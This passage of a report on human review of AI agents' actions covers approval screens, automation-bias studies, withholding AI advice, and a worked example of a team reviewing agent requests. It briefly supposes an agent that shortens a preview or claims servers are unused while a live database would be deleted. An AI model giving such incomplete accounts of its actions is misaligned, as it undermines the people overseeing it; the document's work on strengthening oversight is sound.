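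Showing people the complete log doesn't solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) reports that several of the software practitioners interviewed skip the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants found the agent's logs long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. One participant believed the log's statement that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart contained only two.

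In the third study, participants used a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a company shouldn't judge an approval screen by how quickly people use it or how confident they feel.

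The best evidence on approvals supports showing approvers both the action and its consequences, which raised the catch rate in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The table shows why the command alone may not be enough.

| | Agent's summary | Exact command | Preview from the system that will run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The purpose and the agent's reasons | What will run | What will change |
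| What it can miss | Anything the agent leaves out | Effects that depend on other files or settings | Later consequences, and changes made after the preview |
| Cost | Almost none | A reviewer who can read it | Work to build, and some tools offer no preview |

Grigorev saw the exact command, but only a preview would have shown him the database. Software should take the preview directly from the system that will carry out the action, because an agent that copies it into a report can shorten it. The approval should cover only the action in the preview and lapse if the action or its effects change before it runs.

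### Judging before reading the recommendation

A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested an answer and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

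Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | The three think-first designs |
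|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs made participants less likely to follow wrong advice without lowering overall accuracy. But participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and people without the AI did much better on the same questions. The three designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than making people wait.

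In both of the more recent studies by Recchia and colleagues, people still moved towards the model's answer after recording their own. Neither study had a group that skipped the first judgement, so recording it may have reduced the model's influence somewhat, but it didn't eliminate it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether asking people questions about an AI system's plan makes them less likely to accept faulty work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and draft, and put an error in three of the tasks. Before giving feedback on the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer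 faulty drafts than those asked about changes, but neither group differed reliably from people who were asked no questions.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but in their own statistical model, the odds of accurate feedback were about half as high for people who answered those questions as for people who answered none, after adjusting for differences between tasks and participants. These contradictory results give a company little reason to add such questions to its approval screen.

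Recording a judgement also takes time, and people may dislike doing it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) repeats the finding that users gave the lowest ratings to the 2021 designs that worked best, but the published averages show less dislike than this suggests. Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the system and their wish to use it again were not reliably lower. Participants who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so popularity is a poor reason to choose a design.

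Nobody seems to have tested this order on agent approvals. It is worth trying for the few requests that could do serious harm, provided the reviewer can see the action's effects before she judges, since she can't judge independently from the agent's report alone. The recorded answers are useful in any case, because they show how often the agent's explanation changes her mind.

### When to withhold advice

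Software that can detect when its advice is unreliable could withhold it and leave the decision to the person. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have often evaluated it in simulations that assume people then decide as well as they would have without any AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. For each of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. They judged the first three patients without the AI model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the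 conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| | Clinician alone | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the software withheld bad advice, unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the advice. A rough calculation from these rates gives a *d′*, a measure of how well clinicians could tell patients who needed treatment from those who didn't, of about 0.75 for clinicians alone, 0.1 with the AI's prediction and 0.4 when the software withheld it. Withholding the prediction therefore reversed only about half the loss.

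The clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition if the model didn't mention it, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that an omission didn't mean the condition was absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools, but by only two among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant, and the experienced users also differed from the others in age and profession.

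Everyone judged the unassisted patients first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with unassisted clinicians. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which of the software's predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong without knowing the diagnoses, so it would let some bad advice through.

A classifier that displays warnings about some dangers but not others could mislead reviewers in the same way. A label such as "not assessed" may not fix this, since the clinicians saw a similar message. It is probably safer to hide all automated ratings until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which withholding all of the AI's advice on a case reduced the harm. Benk and Miller's results also somewhat favour showing evidence without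 a recommendation, but they are not conclusive.

### Reviewers, working hours and feedback

Mitchell and colleagues listed more than 20 measures to help people oversee agents, but did not test them. The table covers some of their main proposals and gives the most relevant test of each.

| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | Choosing ingredients with AI advice | Less deference to wrong advice, in a pooled test of three designs |
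| Ask about the assumptions behind an approval | Reviewing AI plans for writing tasks | Contradictory |
| Run automated checks before human review | Actions by coding agents | Much higher catch rate than people alone |
| Plant known errors | Agent approvals, letter searches | A good measure, but only a narrow benefit as a remedy |
| Track review times | Checking AI-extracted figures | A weak guide to individual mistakes |
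| Enforce breaks | Nurses' calls, mammogram reading | No clear effect on decisions or detection |
| Separate the reviewer from the person who benefits | None on agent approvals | Unknown |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | None; a new proposal | Unknown |

Breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate reviewers don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing that she is tired, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. That is an advantage even where the evidence for these measures is thin. But monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to keep a request open for longer without reading it.

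Separating the reviewer from the user has a trade-off. Grigorev had a reason to approve because he wanted his own job finished. A colleague would have had less reason to approve, but might not have known what he meant by "duplicates". The approval screen should therefore include the user's original instruction, and the reviewer should be able to ask the user about it without going through the agent.

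Reviewers need to know the systems they are protecting. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest choosing reviewers for their technical skill over their familiarity with agents.

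Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round, saw their results, and then fixed 51% in the second. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed, so a company can't use reviewers' confidence to judge whether feedback has worked.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. This suggests that a few seconds of checking are rarely enough, although the longer time includes the repair, so five more minutes of checking might not have revealed the missed defects. Those who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that monitored keystrokes might therefore wrongly conclude that its best reviewers were idle.

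### A team with 400 requests a day

For example, a software company's agents might make 400 requests a day, and the company might want people to decide ten of them. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Route | Requests a day | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead and enters the log | 320 | Reading files, editing code that developers can restore |
| Automated check allows it | 66 | Installing an approved package on a test server |
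| Automated check blocks it | 4 | Sending data to an unknown website |
| A person decides | 10 | Deleting live data, changing permissions, paying a supplier |

Seven of the ten are on a list of actions that always need a person's approval. The automated check sends the other three to a person because it can't determine whether the user authorised them. Two trained reviewers share the work.

One of today's requests is to remove some old servers. The approval screen has five parts, from top to bottom.

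| Part of the screen | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Remove last month's test servers. Leave customer systems alone." | The user's own words |
| Action | The full command and the account it will run in | The software around the agent |
| Effects | Six servers and one database removed; the database was in use four minutes ago; no separate backup | A preview from the cloud service |
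| First judgement | One line on what will change, then allow, refuse or unsure | The reviewer |
| Explanation | "This removes only the unused test servers." | The agent; hidden until the reviewer completes the part above |

The reviewer works through the screen in this order:

1. She reads the user's instruction (half a minute).
2. She reads the command and its effects (two minutes).
3. She records her first judgement (half a minute).
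4. She opens the agent's explanation and looks for conflicts with the effects (one minute).
5. She checks one fact outside the report, such as who uses the database (one and a half minutes).
6. She allows or refuses the action, with one click either way (half a minute).

In this case, she would notice the database at step 2, before the agent could tell her that everything was unused. She would refuse, and the agent would have to submit a new request that covers only the servers.

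Ten six-minute reviews take an hour a day. The second reviewer spends another 12 minutes judging the two most dangerous requests without knowing the first reviewer's answers, and either reviewer can block them. The reviewers also spend 15 minutes auditing 15 of the requests that went ahead without human approval. The total is 87 minutes, less than the 100 minutes needed to spend 15 seconds on each of the 400 requests. If the two reviewers disagree and have time, they could work through an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix.

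Suppose that of every 100 dangerous requests, the automated check blocks 40, 45 go to a reviewer and 15 go ahead without review. If reviewers catch 75% of the dangerous requests they see, the procedure stops about 74 in total. Reviewers mistakenly approve about 11 and never see the other 15. Improving the rules that decide which requests get reviewed could therefore prevent more harm than training the reviewers.

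The sorting also raises the share of dangerous requests among those that reviewers see. The company receives 2,000 requests in a five-day week, two of them dangerous. Reviewers see 50 of the 2,000, including about 0.9 dangerous ones on average, so the dangerous share rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. Dangerous requests are still rare enough for the prevalence effect to matter.

### What would show the procedure failing

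The company needs to plant actions at two points. Some should enter before the sorting, to test whether dangerous requests are blocked or sent to a person. Others should go straight to the approval screen, to test the reviewers. Planting one a week on the screen would give only about 50 results a year, so a company that wants to notice a decline in reviewers' performance within weeks has to plant more.

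Several other signs would call for changes:

- Reviewers refuse planted actions in their first judgement, then allow them after reading the agent's explanation. The company should then consider removing the explanation from the screen.
- The daily audit finds an irreversible action that went ahead without review, which means that the sorting rules have a gap.
- The number of requests reaching people rises from ten a day to 30. Reviews would then take three hours, and reviewers would probably start to rush.
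- First judgements become copies of one another, or the usual review time falls from six minutes to one. Either may mean that reviewers have stopped checking.
- Reviewers refuse so many harmless requests that users start running their agents in a mode that skips approval.

If reviewers refuse no dangerous requests for four weeks, apart from planted ones, that could also be a warning. On these assumptions, they should refuse between two and three in that time, and if the procedure works as designed, the chance that they refuse none is only about 7%. The agents may have become safer, or dangerous requests may be getting through, and the company should search the logs to find out which.
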